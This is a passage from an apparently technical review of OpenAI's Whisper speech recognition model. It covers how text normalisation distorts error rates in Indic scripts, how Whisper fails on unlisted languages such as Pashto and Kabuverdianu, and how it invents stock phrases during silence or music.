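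The last of these rules causes serious problems in many Asian scripts. A combining mark is a character that attaches to another one. The dots on the Finnish "ä" are kept because the normaliser first merges the letter and its dots into a single character, which the Unicode text standard classes as a letter. In Hindi, most vowels after a consonant are combining marks, and they have no merged form. The words का ("kā") and की ("kī") are the masculine and feminine forms of "of". The normaliser removes the vowel sign from both, leaving क, so if Whisper writes one instead of the other, the score does not count the error.

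The spaces also break words into pieces. Manohar, Pillai and Sherly (2024) show in *What is lost in Normalization?* that the normaliser splits the two-word Malayalam sentence for "This is an example" into five fragments. If a model gets one consonant wrong in the second word, the WER is 50% without normalisation, because one of two words is wrong, but 20% with it, because one of five fragments is wrong.

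Manohar and colleagues ran Whisper small on FLEURS and calculated the WER with and without the normaliser. They did the same for versions that others had fine-tuned on each language.

| Language | WER without normaliser | WER with normaliser | Reduction | Reduction for the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 86.9% | 65.0% | 21.9 points | 10.7 points |
| Tamil | 93.3% | 51.8% | 41.5 points | 21.3 points |
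| Malayalam | 287.4% | 135.2% | 152.2 points | 34.1 points |

The normaliser lowered the original model's WER by only 5.1 points in English and 3.2 in Finnish. Some of the reduction in the Indian languages is legitimate, because the normaliser removes punctuation that should not count. Manohar and colleagues did not measure that part separately, which would have required a normaliser that removes punctuation but keeps the vowel signs. Still, punctuation is unlikely to explain a reduction of 20 to 150 points when it makes so little difference in English and Finnish.

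The absolute figures are also uncertain. For the same model, test set and normaliser, Radford and colleagues report a WER of 38.4% in Hindi, while Manohar and colleagues report 65.0%. Manohar and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from their own use of FLEURS's raw transcripts, which keep the original punctuation and formatting.

Because the normaliser ignores vowel errors, the WERs above for large-v2 in Hindi, Marathi, Nepali, Kannada and Tamil are too low. Marathi and Nepali are therefore probably closer to the fourth-root prediction than they appear. Nepali would probably have missed OpenAI's 50% cutoff for supported languages if vowel errors had counted, since it qualified by less than three points. The bad results in Telugu and Bengali stand, because their WERs were about 100% even with vowel errors ignored.

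In other ways, the basic rules make results for non-English languages look worse. The English normaliser converts "ten thousand dollars" to "$10000", removes "um" and "uh", and unifies British and American spelling. The basic version does none of this. If a Polish reference spells out a number and the model writes it in digits, the correct number counts as an error. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026) examines how much of the WER in various languages comes from such differences. It notes that the multilingual evaluations of NVIDIA's models and the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of speech recognition models, still use Whisper's normalisation. Kashiwagi and colleagues also used it, and Manohar and colleagues report that Meta and AssemblyAI have too.

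Comparisons between models in the same language are much more reliable than comparisons between languages, because the same rules apply to each model. *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation* (2024) notes that different scripts need different rules and that writing them for hundreds of languages is hardly practical. It proposes the character error rate (CER) instead, which avoids the problem of broken words. But the text must still contain its vowel signs, because the CER can't count errors in signs that the normaliser has deleted.

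### Read speech and everyday speech

FLEURS consists of clear read speech, and large-v2 often does worse on other recordings of the same language:

| Language | FLEURS | Common Voice | VoxPopuli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 21.5% | 21.9% | |
| Welsh | 33.0% | 34.2% | |
| Estonian | 21.9% | 35.1% | 28.7% |
| Italian | 4.0% | 7.1% | 19.0% |
| Arabic | 16.0% | 53.8% | |
| Serbian | 33.9% | 70.5% | |

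VoxPopuli consists of speeches in the European Parliament. Common Voice and FLEURS are both read speech, so differences between them must have other causes, such as the microphones, the sentences or the style of the reference transcripts. In Arabic, the normaliser may again be partly responsible. Arabic writers can add short vowels as combining marks but usually leave them out. If a reference includes them and the model's output does not, the normaliser splits the reference words into separate letters, so correct words count as errors.

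Spontaneous speech can be much harder to transcribe. Kashiwagi and colleagues tested large-v3 on the Corpus of Spontaneous Japanese, which contains simulated lectures with many hesitations. Its CER was between 16.5% and 18.4%, compared with 4.5% on FLEURS. Part of the gap arises because the reference transcripts include filler words, which Whisper tends to leave out, so a transcript that many users would prefer gets a worse score. The Sony model had a CER of 3.4% to 5.1%, but its training data included recordings from this corpus.

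Models can also rank differently on read speech and conversation. *Assessing the Feasibility of Lightweight Whisper Models for Low-Resource Urdu Transcription* (Antall and Akhtar, 2025) cites a comparison by Arif and colleagues in which Meta's SeamlessM4T was more accurate than Whisper on read Urdu but less accurate on conversation. A developer who chose between them based on FLEURS could pick the worse model for phone calls.

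The most serious failures rarely appear in carefully prepared recordings. Zolkepli searched 8,000 clips from each of several collections for cases where large-v3 got stuck in a loop or wrote words where there was no speech. Zolkepli found one such clip in a clean collection of read speech and 235 in recordings of meetings. These collections are mostly English, so the result does not show how the difference between read speech and meetings varies by language.

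### Could FLEURS be in the training data?

A model's score will be too good if it saw the test recordings or their transcripts during training. Radford and colleagues removed overlapping transcripts for the test sets they considered most at risk, but they name only TED-LIUM 3, a collection of TED talks, and do not say whether they checked FLEURS. The risk is greater for large-v3 because FLEURS had been public for more than a year when OpenAI released the model, and OpenAI has not disclosed which audio it used for training.

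There is no direct evidence of contamination. Kashiwagi and colleagues at Sony trained their model partly on FLEURS and used 30,000 hours of Japanese, but large-v3 still did slightly better on the Japanese part of the test. Contamination could explain this result, but so could large-v3's much larger and more varied training data. Kashiwagi and colleagues point to the limited variety of their recordings, most of which were read speech.

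A small test in Urdu suggests that the FLEURS results of the older models are realistic for read speech. Antall and Akhtar asked ten speakers to read new sentences into their phones and laptops, and collected 36 recordings totaling about ten minutes. Since the recordings were new, Whisper could not have trained on them.

| Version | WER on the new Urdu recordings | WER on FLEURS |
|---|---|---|
| tiny | 67.1% | 65.2% |
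| base | 53.7% | 52.0% |
| small | 33.7% | 37.3% |

The averages are close, although the test was small and used slightly different rules for cleaning up the text. The small model's WER varied widely between recordings, from 17% to 58%, so even an accurate average for a language is of little use for predicting the results a particular speaker will get.

### English scores hide losses elsewhere

Developers often compare versions of Whisper on LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobooks. In Zolkepli's tests, large-v3 and turbo both had a WER of 3.5% on LibriSpeech, but turbo's mean CER across the 58 FLEURS languages was two thirds higher than large-v3's. A version that another group had fine-tuned for Malay also scored 3.5% in English, but its median CER on FLEURS was 105%.

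## What does Whisper write when it hears a language it was not trained to transcribe?

Whisper usually produces some text when it hears a language it was not trained to transcribe. It may spell the words by sound, switch to another language, repeat one word dozens of times or skip most of the speech. Any of these can bring the word error rate (WER) close to or above 100%, so the WER alone does not show which one occurred.

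### Guessing the language

Radford and colleagues found that Whisper identified the correct language 64.5% of the time across the 102 languages in FLEURS, while earlier models with supervised training for the task scored up to 77.7%. Whisper's training data did not include 20 of those languages, so it was bound to get them wrong and could score at most 82/102, or 80.4%. On the 82 languages in its training data, its accuracy was 80.3%, which is close to that maximum only by coincidence.

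Whisper cannot answer "none of these" because of the way it chooses. The decoder gives each of the 99 language tokens a score $z$, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(\text{language } l \mid x)=\frac{e^{z_l}}{\sum_{k=1}^{99} e^{z_k}}$$

The probabilities add up to 100% whatever the audio $x$ contains. Suppose there were only three languages, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The formula gives them 67%, 24% and 9%. If the next recording fits all three much worse and every score drops by ten, the probabilities stay the same, because only the differences between the scores matter. A language can therefore get a high probability merely because the others fit even less well.

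Software could treat a low top probability as a sign of an unknown language, but Whisper was not trained to give low probabilities in that case. Every training clip with speech carried one of the 99 language labels, so "another language" was never the right answer.

Whisper may misidentify a language even when it has a token for it. *Benchmarking Multilingual Speech Models on Pashto* (Rahman, 2026) notes, citing earlier tests by Sehar and colleagues, that Whisper almost always mistakes Pashto for another language unless the user sets the Pashto token.

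### What the output looks like

In *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text*, Zolkepli (2026) ran the released large-v3 model on 50 languages with little training data and printed one example each for six of them. Whisper was not trained to transcribe four of the six. One is Breton, a token-only language, and Zolkepli set its token. The other three, Fon (spoken in Benin), Khasi (north-eastern India) and Nigerian Fulfulde, are unlisted, so the model had to predict a token.

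| Language | What large-v3 wrote | What the speaker said | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fon | E no gubu teme temele, bono sodo ak bume. | E no gu bo tenme tenme le bo no so do akpo me. | Spelling by sound |
| Breton | Plijout a radin sellet ou zerskrin wel. | Plijout a ra din sellet ouzh ar skinwel. | Spelling by sound |
| Khasi | Kami berterima kasih kerana menonton. | Haba u Jakob u la wan na lyngkha … | Another language, most of the speech missing |
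| Nigerian Fulfulde | Awa video mnayaj mnayaj mnayaj … | A wawa wiide o ɗumajum … | Repetition loop |

In the Fon sentence, 11 of the 13 words count as errors, a WER of 85%, mostly because Whisper put spaces in the wrong places. If spaces are ignored, only 5 of the 33 letters are wrong or missing, so the model transcribed the sounds fairly well. The Breton sentence, which means "I like watching television", is similar, with a WER of 62.5% and a character error rate (CER) of about 21%.

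The Khasi speaker read a Bible passage of more than 40 words about Jacob and Leah. The model output only one Malay sentence, meaning "We thank you for watching". A reader who knows neither language might take this for a valid transcript of a short clip.

The Fulfulde output begins with a plausible mishearing of "wiide o" as "video". The decoder then repeats "mnayaj" well over a hundred times.

For each language, Zolkepli chose the clip with the median error after fine-tuning. One clip per language cannot show how common each outcome is, and all six languages use the Latin alphabet. For languages written in the Latin alphabet, the Whisper models also transcribed 18% of the clips in another script before fine-tuning.

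Two more outcomes are easiest to see when a speaker mixes languages. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a study of failures in dictation software, uses recordings that combine English with another language and checks whether the software omits the non-English part or replaces it with different text. For Arabic, Hindi and Mandarin, the study also counts how often the replacement is romanised (written in Latin letters) and how often it is in English. An English replacement may preserve the meaning and a romanised one may preserve the sounds, but WER counts both as errors.

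English words can disappear in the same way when the user sets the language token to another language. Zolkepli tested 20 models as released, including several Whisper versions, on Gujarati, Burmese and Tajik sentences with English phrases mixed in. The median model wrote only 12% of the English words in English and put the rest into the other language's script or left them out. The voices were synthetic, so the figure may differ for people who switch languages naturally.

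### Pashto, a token-only language

The most detailed study of a single token-only language is Rahman's test of Pashto, which has 60 to 80 million speakers. Rahman ran seven Whisper versions on 512 FLEURS clips and 13,643 Common Voice clips, always with the Pashto token and the instruction to transcribe. For comparison, Rahman also tested three models that Meta built for many more languages: MMS-1B, SeamlessM4T-v2 and the smallest Omnilingual model.

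Rahman also checked which script each model used on FLEURS. Pashto adds its own letters to the Arabic alphabet. Rahman counted an output as Pashto script if most of its characters came from the Arabic block of Unicode and at least one was specific to Pashto. Text in Arabic letters with no Pashto-specific letters counted as Arabic, Dari or Urdu.

| Model | WER, FLEURS | CER, FLEURS | WER, Common Voice | Pashto script | Arabic script without Pashto letters |
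|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 297.0% | 337.7% | 274.6% | 0.0% | 6.4% |
| Whisper base | 118.2% | 142.7% | 171.4% | 0.0% | 42.6% |
| Whisper small | 100.6% | 49.3% | 120.4% | 0.0% | 97.5% |
| Whisper medium | 204.6% | 139.5% | 461.2% | 0.0% | 29.5% |
| Whisper large-v2 | 95.7% | 54.2% | 107.2% | 0.0% | 71.5% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 89.8% | 35.1% | 95.4% | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 91.8% | 40.8% | 110.2% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
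| MMS-1B | 43.8% | 16.3% | 62.3% | 95.1% | 4.9% |
| SeamlessM4T-v2 | 44.0% | 21.4% | 39.7% | 97.1% | |
| Omnilingual 300M | 48.0% | 18.1% | 45.1% | 93.8% | |

Large-v3 is the only Whisper version with a WER below 100% on both test sets. Its result on FLEURS is close to the 89.0% that Kashiwagi and colleagues measured, so the figure does not depend on one researcher's set-up. Every run used the Pashto token, but no Whisper version wrote Pashto script in more than 0.8% of its outputs. The other three models wrote it in 93.8% to 97.1% of their outputs and made about half as many word errors on FLEURS as large-v3.

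The Whisper versions also fail in different ways. Tiny wrote Latin letters in 81.6% of its outputs and nothing in about 9%. Large-v2 wrote Latin letters in 28.1%. Rahman's test sorts outputs by script, not by language, so the Latin-letter outputs could be English translations, romanised Pashto or something else. Sehar and colleagues, whom Rahman cites, also found Khmer and Telugu characters in Whisper's transcripts of Pashto.

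### The collapse of the medium model

The medium model is three times the size of small but does far worse. Its WER of 461.2% on Common Voice must come mostly from extra words. Substitutions and deletions together cannot exceed the number of reference words, $N$, so they account for at most 100 percentage points:

$$\frac{I}{N}=\text{WER}-\frac{S+D}{N}\ \ge\ 4.61-1=3.61$$

The model therefore inserted an average of at least 3.6 words for every word the speakers said. Rahman attributes this to repetition loops. In one pattern, the decoder switches to Dari, Persian or Arabic and repeats a short phrase. The medium model also took nearly five times as long per second of audio as MMS-1B, as one would expect if the decoder keeps generating text. On FLEURS, 59.6% of its outputs fitted none of the script categories, and another 1.6% were empty or only one character long.

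OpenAI's own software would probably give a better result, because Rahman always took the most likely token and did not use temperature fallback. To check whether the decoding method mattered, Rahman ran large-v3 on 100 clips with a five-candidate beam search, and the WER changed by less than 1.5 points. But large-v3 already had no obvious problem with loops, so the test is weak evidence of how the medium model would do with the usual safeguards.

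Whisper medium makes fewer errors than small on FLEURS in Hindi, Swahili and Kannada, so its collapse in Pashto does not mean it is generally the worse model. It is unknown why medium loops so often in Pashto.

### What the script test misses

Large-v3 has a CER of 35.1% on Pashto, or roughly one error for every three characters, which would be very unlikely if it were writing unrelated sentences in Arabic or Dari. For large-v3, Rahman therefore goes too far in arguing that a model which writes Arabic script for Pashto speech has not achieved speech recognition "in any interpretable sense".

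In a FLEURS sentence about not needing a small boat on islands and lakes, large-v3 wrote the Pashto word for "boat", کښتۍ, as کختي. It replaced the second letter, a consonant specific to Pashto, with the Arabic letter for "kh", and the final Pashto vowel with an ordinary Arabic one. The other two letters are correct. Much of the sentence consists of Pashto words respelled this way, with letters that Arabic, Persian and Urdu share.

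The script test puts this output in the same category as a fluent sentence in Dari. It cannot distinguish the wrong language from wrong spelling, which Rahman lists as a limitation. It can also pass text full of errors, because a text in Arabic letters needs only one Pashto letter to pass. A Pashto speaker checked the labels of 100 FLEURS outputs and agreed with more than 98% of them. This confirms the sorting by script but doesn't show how much of each output a reader could understand.

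The script test is still useful alongside the error rates. By CER, large-v3 makes about twice as many errors as the Omnilingual model on FLEURS. The script test also shows that the missing letters are a systematic fault rather than random mistakes. Someone searching the transcripts for a word with a Pashto letter in it would almost never find it.

Rahman mentions similar problems with other languages, citing user reports in OpenAI's code repository that Whisper transcribed Hindi speech in Arabic or Persian script and Somali speech in Arabic script. Whisper was trained on 12 hours of transcribed Hindi, so a small amount of training data does not rule out the wrong script. The script in the Hindi case may be that of Urdu, which sounds very similar to Hindi.

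In Assamese, another token-only language, the small model seems to get almost nothing right. *Robust Assamese Speech Recognition through Controlled Fine-Tuning of Whisper Models* (Das, Laskar and colleagues, 2026) reports the percentages by which fine-tuning on Common Voice improved the model's scores. Those percentages imply that the original model had a WER of about 199% and a match error rate of 100%. The match error rate divides the errors by the sum of errors and correct words, so it reaches 100% only when no words are correct, or so few that the rate rounds to 100%.

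### Languages without a token

*Learn and Don't Forget* (Qian, Tang et al., 2024) tested large-v3 on six languages picked at random from the 19 in FLEURS that Whisper does not list. There had been 20 before the model gained a Cantonese token. *BuzzASR* (Singh, Yadavalli et al., 2026) later tested the same model on all 19, using the token of the closest listed language, such as Spanish for Asturian and Kazakh for Kyrgyz. It also added Common Voice recordings where they existed.

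| Language | WER, Qian and colleagues | CER, Qian and colleagues | WER, Singh and colleagues | CER, Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asturian | 47.5% | 13.5% | 51.9% | 14.7% |
| Cebuano | 72.9% | 47.7% | 45.0% | 15.4% |
| Kabuverdianu | 87.8% | 35.2% | 89.9% | 33.0% |
| Kyrgyz | 87.4% | 50.0% | 89.9% | 34.7% |
| Sorani Kurdish | 110.8% | 38.6% | 108.1% | 55.2% |
| Irish | 110.4% | 78.8% | 120.0% | 77.1% |

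Asturian, spoken in northern Spain, has the best result in the first test. It is so close to Spanish that a model can get most letters right by writing something between the two, but about half the words still contain an error. Kabuverdianu, the creole of Cape Verde, takes most of its vocabulary from Portuguese but has its own largely phonetic spelling, which probably explains why its result is so much worse than Asturian's.

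The two studies agree closely on Asturian and Kabuverdianu, but on Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, Singh and colleagues measured a CER a third as high as the earlier team's. Their decoding rules penalised repeated tokens, which suppresses loops, and the two teams may have used different language tokens, but neither paper isolates the cause. The gap is large enough that any single error rate for an unlisted language should be read as a result of the set-up as much as of the model.

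In Singh and colleagues' results, the 19 unlisted languages have a median WER of 107.7% and a median CER of 41.6%. Eleven of them have a WER above 100%, from Oromo (100.8%) to Xhosa (136.7%). In the same test, the 14 token-only languages in FLEURS have a median WER of 89.4% and a median CER of 34.1%. Having a token therefore gives at most a small advantage, and some of the difference may come from the languages themselves.

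In Zulu, the WER is 136.1% but the CER is only 41.3%. Zulu uses one long word where English would use several. If the model writes the right sounds but splits each word into pieces, every piece after the first counts as an insertion, so the WER can pass 100% even when more than half the letters are correct. Xhosa has the same kind of spelling and almost the same scores.

A smaller model does only slightly worse. In *Adaptive Fisher-Whitened Cross-Covariance for Low-Resource Speech Recognition*, Mishra, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran Whisper medium with the tokens of related languages and stopped the decoder whenever it began to loop. The WER was 51.1% in Asturian, 90.5% in Kyrgyz and 114.0% in Sorani Kurdish, each about three points higher than large-v3 scored in the 2024 test. The gap between the two sizes is often much wider for listed languages with little training data. Extra parameters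 do not seem to help much when a model has never learned a language's spelling.

Mishra and colleagues also tested Qwen3-ASR, a newer model from Alibaba whose list of supported languages includes neither Asturian nor Sorani Kurdish. Its word error rate was 48.9% on Asturian and 105.3% on Sorani Kurdish, so the weakness is not specific to Whisper's design.

Zolkepli's test covers more unlisted languages but only 25 clips in each. Large-v3 had an average CER of 32.4% in the 17 languages on its list and 59.6% in the other 33. Zolkepli capped each clip's CER at 100%, so a repetition loop could not count for more than a complete failure. Without the cap, both averages would probably be higher.

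Among the unlisted Latin-script languages in this test, having a relative on Whisper's list made no difference. The CER was 56.5% for the 21 with a listed relative and 55.2% for the four without one. However, Zolkepli counted any two languages in the same top-level family as relatives, which would include English and Bengali. The case of Asturian suggests that a very close listed relative with similar spelling does help.

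Twelve of the 50 languages are not on any model's list, and every model had a CER of at least 46% on them before fine-tuning. That includes the larger Omnilingual models, even though they list more than 1,600 languages. Their advantage in other rare languages comes from being trained on them, so it does not extend to languages they were not trained on.

Some published comparisons do not show what Whisper does in an unlisted language. *WaxalNet* (2026), a benchmark of spontaneous speech in 19 African languages, reports "n/a" for Whisper in every language for which Whisper has no language token. Even the best released model that covers all 19, Omnilingual-7B, has an average word error rate of 52.3%.

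### Borrowing another language's token

A user with a recording in an unlisted language has to choose the language token of a listed one or let the model predict one. To test how much this choice matters for Irish, Qian and colleagues tried the tokens for the four languages that share the most characters and text tokens with it.

| Token | WER in Irish | CER in Irish |
|---|---|---|
| English | 110.4% | 78.8% |
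| Spanish | 107.3% | 79.2% |
| Welsh | 108.0% | 62.3% |
| Occitan | 90.1% | 45.6% |

Occitan, a Romance language of southern France, gave much better results than Welsh, the only Celtic language of the four, so the closest relative is not always the best choice. Occitan is a token-only language, so its token never came before a transcript in the published training data. The token may therefore push the decoder less strongly towards the spelling of any one language, but nobody has tested this explanation.

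The researchers also trained an artificial token for Irish and left the rest of the model unchanged. This gave a WER of 81.4% and a CER of 41.5%, roughly the best any token could achieve. Most of the errors remained, so the token is not their only cause.

Zolkepli gave each unlisted language a new token set to the average of the existing ones, with mixed results. Before any training, this lowered large-v3's character error rate over all 50 languages from 50.3% to 45.1% but raised the medium model's from 63.7% to 76.4%.

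### Why translation can work where transcription fails

Qian and colleagues ran the same six unlisted languages with the "translate" token and scored the English output with BLEU.

| Language | WER of the transcript | BLEU of the English translation |
|---|---|---|
| Kabuverdianu | 87.8% | 32.3 |
| Asturian | 47.5% | 27.6 |
| Cebuano | 72.9% | 8.8 |
| Kyrgyz | 87.4% | 4.7 |
| Sorani Kurdish | 110.8% | 2.2 |
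| Irish | 110.4% | 1.7 |

Nearly nine in ten words are wrong in Whisper's transcripts of Kabuverdianu, but its translations from the language score as high as large-v2's translations from French.

As with Malayalam and Bengali, the model can recognise some Kabuverdianu speech that it cannot spell, probably helped by its training on Portuguese. To transcribe the speech, the decoder must use spellings it has never learned, but to translate it, the decoder only has to write English, the language it handles best. For example, the Kabuverdianu word for "house" is "kaza", and the Portuguese word is "casa". If the model recognises the word but writes "casa", the transcript contains an error, yet the same recognition is enough to produce "house" in the translation.

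This works only if the model can recognise the words. Irish has no close relative with much training data, and both tasks fail for it. Kyrgyz is close to Kazakh, which is on Whisper's language list, but translations from Kyrgyz are poor too, probably because Whisper learned far less from Kazakh than from Spanish or Portuguese.

For someone who needs only the gist of a recording, the "translate" token may therefore be more useful than the "transcribe" token in languages such as Kabuverdianu. But mistakes can be harder to notice in a translation than in a transcript, which often looks like nonsense to a speaker of the language when it is bad. The English reads fluently even when it is wrong, so an English reader may not be able to tell.

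Whisper can also translate English into another language without being told to, as Peng and colleagues showed with the Russian token. Zolkepli tested large-v3 on Malaysian recordings in which speakers use both Malay and English. With the Malay token and the instruction to transcribe, the model wrote Malay for 57 of the 91 clips that were mostly English, compared with nine when it chose the token itself. The overall CER was 14.9% with the Malay token and 8.9% without it. Setting a recording's main language by hand is essential for Pashto, but it can increase errors when speakers switch between languages.

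## When does Whisper invent text, and is it worse in poorly covered languages?

Whisper invents text most often when there is no speech, such as during a long pause or while music plays. Several teams have measured how often this happens, mostly in English. It is much less certain whether Whisper also invents more text when people speak poorly covered languages. In those languages, invented text is hard to tell apart from a very inaccurate transcription.

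### Hallucinations, misheard words and loops

A hallucination is text with no basis in the audio, whereas a misheard word resembles what the speaker said. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) gives "the sky" transcribed as "this guy" as an example of mishearing. In a repetition loop, the model repeats the same words, often after a correct beginning. Barański and colleagues count loops as hallucinations, while *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (Frieske and Shi, 2024) treats them as a separate kind of error. Two studies can therefore report different hallucination rates for the same transcripts.

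Whisper can also loop when the audio contains speech. Zolkepli built 1,440 clips in which a voice repeats something a known number of times. In the worst 5% of clips, turbo wrote at least 18 times as many repetitions as it should have. Large-v3 had no such problem in at least 95% of all the clips.

The word error rate (WER) does not distinguish these errors. Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, print two examples from recordings made in people's homes:

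| What the speaker said | What Whisper wrote | WER | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| hungry action hippos fruit | Humm reaction in hippos fruit? | 75% | Misheard words |
| ripped ocean jumper | Thank you. | 100% | Hallucination |

"Thank you" counts as two substitutions and a deletion, so it has the same WER as an empty transcript, which counts as three deletions. A hallucination can also have a low WER. In an example that Atwany and colleagues made up, the speaker says that a patient should take paracetamol and rest for two days, but the transcript has amoxicillin and immediate surgery instead. Only five of the 14 words count as errors, so the WER is 36%.

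WER is undefined for a recording without speech, because the correct transcript has no words to divide by. But hallucinations are easy to count in such recordings. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) points out that any text the model produces for them is invented.

In their work on Assamese, Das and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the number of output words that match no position in the correct transcript, divided by the length of that transcript. This is close to counting insertions. "Thank you" in the table would score zero, because the alignment pairs both words with words the speaker said, while a long loop would score very high. Das and colleagues warn that long outputs can inflate the rate.

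### English speech with long pauses

*Careless Whisper* (2024), by Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, is the best-known study of Whisper's hallucinations. It used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings of people with the language disorder aphasia. According to Zolkepli's summary, about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these hallucinations, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence or implied a false authority.

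Speakers who paused for longer had more hallucinations in their transcripts. Long pauses are a symptom of aphasia, so people with aphasia are at greater risk. The study is about English and predates Whisper's turbo model. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) tested a fine-tuned version of Whisper on the same recordings and found no harmful hallucinations, but the model got stuck repeating text on ten recordings.

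An experiment by Barański and colleagues suggests that the pauses themselves are a cause. The team took 80 recordings that large-v3 had transcribed correctly and added other sounds before the speech, after it, or both. They counted how many of the new transcripts contained a loop or a phrase from a list of known hallucinations.

| Length of added sound | Transcripts with a loop or a known hallucination |
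|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.3% |
| 10 seconds | 11.9% |
| 20 seconds | 27.8% |
| 30 seconds | 44.5% |

The speech was the same each time, so the added sound must have caused the errors. Silence had a similar effect to noise. The error rate rises sharply once a recording is longer than 30 seconds, when Whisper needs a second window that may contain little or no speech.

### Silence, music and other sounds

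Zolkepli tested several versions on audio without speech. The table shows the percentage of clips for which each version wrote at least one word:

| Audio | Clips | large-v2 | large-v3 | turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence with faint background noise | 42 | 85.7% | 61.9% | 59.5% |
| Music | 600 | 98.7% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Other sounds | 1,168 | 98.8% | 89.9% | 80.7% |

All three versions wrote something for every clip, if punctuation counts as output. The models had to predict the language token, and the test ran without temperature fallback. The figures for silence are the least certain because they come from only 42 clips, and large-v3 and turbo differ by just one clip. Some of the music may contain singing.

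In *The Null Token Knows*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) also found that large-v3 wrote words for 97% of music clips but only 25% of silent ones. The medium model invented words for nearly all clips of music and noise but wrote nothing for silence. So the results for silence depend heavily on the model version and on how researchers produce the silence.

In the largest test, Barański and colleagues ran large-v3 on 301,317 files without speech or music, with the language set to English, and the model invented text for 40.3% of them. This is less than half of Zolkepli's rate for other sounds, possibly because the team used OpenAI's software, which can discard a window as silent. The rate also varied with clip length when the team cut or extended 200 files, from 52.1% at one second to 11.6% at ten seconds and 62.3% at 30 seconds.

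Ordinary test sets hide this problem because their recordings are cut to the parts where someone speaks. Zolkepli searched several collections for loops and invented words and found that large-v3 produced one or the other in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, a collection of uncut YouTube sounds. The figure was 0.41% for GigaSpeech, which also draws on YouTube but keeps only the speech.

### Stock phrases

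Whisper often invents the same phrases. In the large test by Barański and colleagues, "thank you" and "thanks for watching" accounted for 35% of all hallucinations, and the ten most common outputs accounted for half. Another frequent phrase was "subtitles by the amara org community", a credit to a website where volunteers subtitle videos.

The phrases differ between languages. Gaido, Papi and colleagues (2024), in *MOSEL*, used large-v3 to transcribe recordings in 23 official languages of the European Union, and in some languages it reduced entire segments to a single common word. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found a German subtitle credit at the end of a transcribed conversation. These are some of the phrases that the various studies report:

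| Language | Phrase | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Malay | terima kasih kerana menonton | thank you for watching |
| Russian | Prodolzhenie sleduet | to be continued |
| Czech | Děkuji | thank you |
| Lithuanian | Ačiū | thank you |
| German | Untertitel von … | subtitles by … |

The phrases probably come from video subtitles in the training data. If a subtitle file shows a credit during closing music, the model learns to output a credit when the audio contains music. Barański and colleagues also consider video transcripts a strong factor, but nobody can check this directly without the training data.

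Zolkepli combined four public lists into a collection of 40,891 invented phrases in 100 languages. About nine in ten appeared only once, so the number of stock phrases is much smaller. On real recordings without speech, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs and 72.1% of turbo's exactly matched an entry in the collection.

Whisper can also output a stock phrase in place of real speech. The Malay sentence that large-v3 wrote for the Bible passage in Khasi is almost identical to the Malay phrase in the table. This is a single example, but it shows that the model can treat speech it does not recognise much like silence or music.

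### Recordings unlike audiobooks

If unfamiliar speech causes hallucinations, they should be more common in poorly covered languages. Atwany and colleagues studied the related question of whether models hallucinate more on English recordings that differ from clean audiobooks. They tested about 20 speech recognition models, many of them versions of Whisper, on up to 1,000 examples from each dataset.

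An OpenAI language model, GPT-4o mini, compared each output with the correct transcript and classified it as a hallucination, another error or no error. The team defined the hallucination error rate (HER) as

$$\text{HER}=\frac{\text{outputs classified as hallucinations}}{\text{all outputs}}$$

Invented content and serious changes of meaning counted as hallucinations. Loops and words that merely sounded similar did not.

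| Recordings | WER, large-v3 | HER, large-v3 | WER, tiny | HER, tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks (LibriSpeech) | 2.2% | 0.3% | 7.6% | 1.7% |
| Mock medical consultations | 19.2% | 4.5% | 32.8% | 16.8% |
| Legal proceedings | 18.8% | 15.4% | 38.6% | 31.6% |
| Meetings | 23.4% | 10.1% | 40.3% | 26.3% |
| Speech recorded at home | 32.4% | 15.8% | 122.1% | 41.9% |
| Air traffic control | 65.3% | 17.6% | 110.3% | 63.9% |

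Large-v3 has almost the same WER on medical and legal recordings, but its hallucination rate is more than three times as high on the legal ones. On air traffic control recordings, the WER is misleadingly high because models may write "23" where the correct transcript has "two three".

To measure how much a dataset differs from LibriSpeech, the team compared the average internal representations $h$ of the two across the $L$ layers of a network:

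$$\text{CMD}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left\|\mathbb{E}[h_l^{\text{LibriSpeech}}]-\mathbb{E}[h_l^{\text{other}}]\right\|_2^2$$

The hallucination rate rose further above its LibriSpeech level as this distance increased, with a correlation of 0.91. The WER also rose with distance, but the correlation was slightly weaker.

The result is only indirect evidence about languages, because every dataset was in English and distance was measured from a set of audiobooks, not from Whisper's training data. The classification of hallucinations is also imprecise. On 500 outputs with a high WER, two human reviewers agreed with each other 71% of the time, and GPT-4o mini agreed with a reviewer 60% of the time. A misheard word that reverses the meaning of a sentence can count as a hallucination, which would make the hallucination rate very hard to interpret in a language where Whisper mishears most words.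 Atwany and colleagues note that such classifiers are largely untested in languages with little data.

### Hallucination rates by language

Borodin and colleagues come closest to comparing languages. They ran the small model on audio without speech, with each of 15 language tokens, and counted the clips for which it wrote words. The table shows nine of the languages, with their transcription hours from the 2022 paper by Radford and colleagues.

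| Language token | Transcription hours | Clips with invented words |
|---|---|---|
| English | 438,218 | 63% |
| Chinese | 23,446 | 100% |
| German | 13,344 | 81% |
| Spanish | 11,100 | 90% |
| Russian | 9,761 | 100% |
| Korean | 7,993 | 92% |
| Japanese | 7,054 | 100% |
| Arabic | 739 | 100% |
| Hindi | 12 | 86% |

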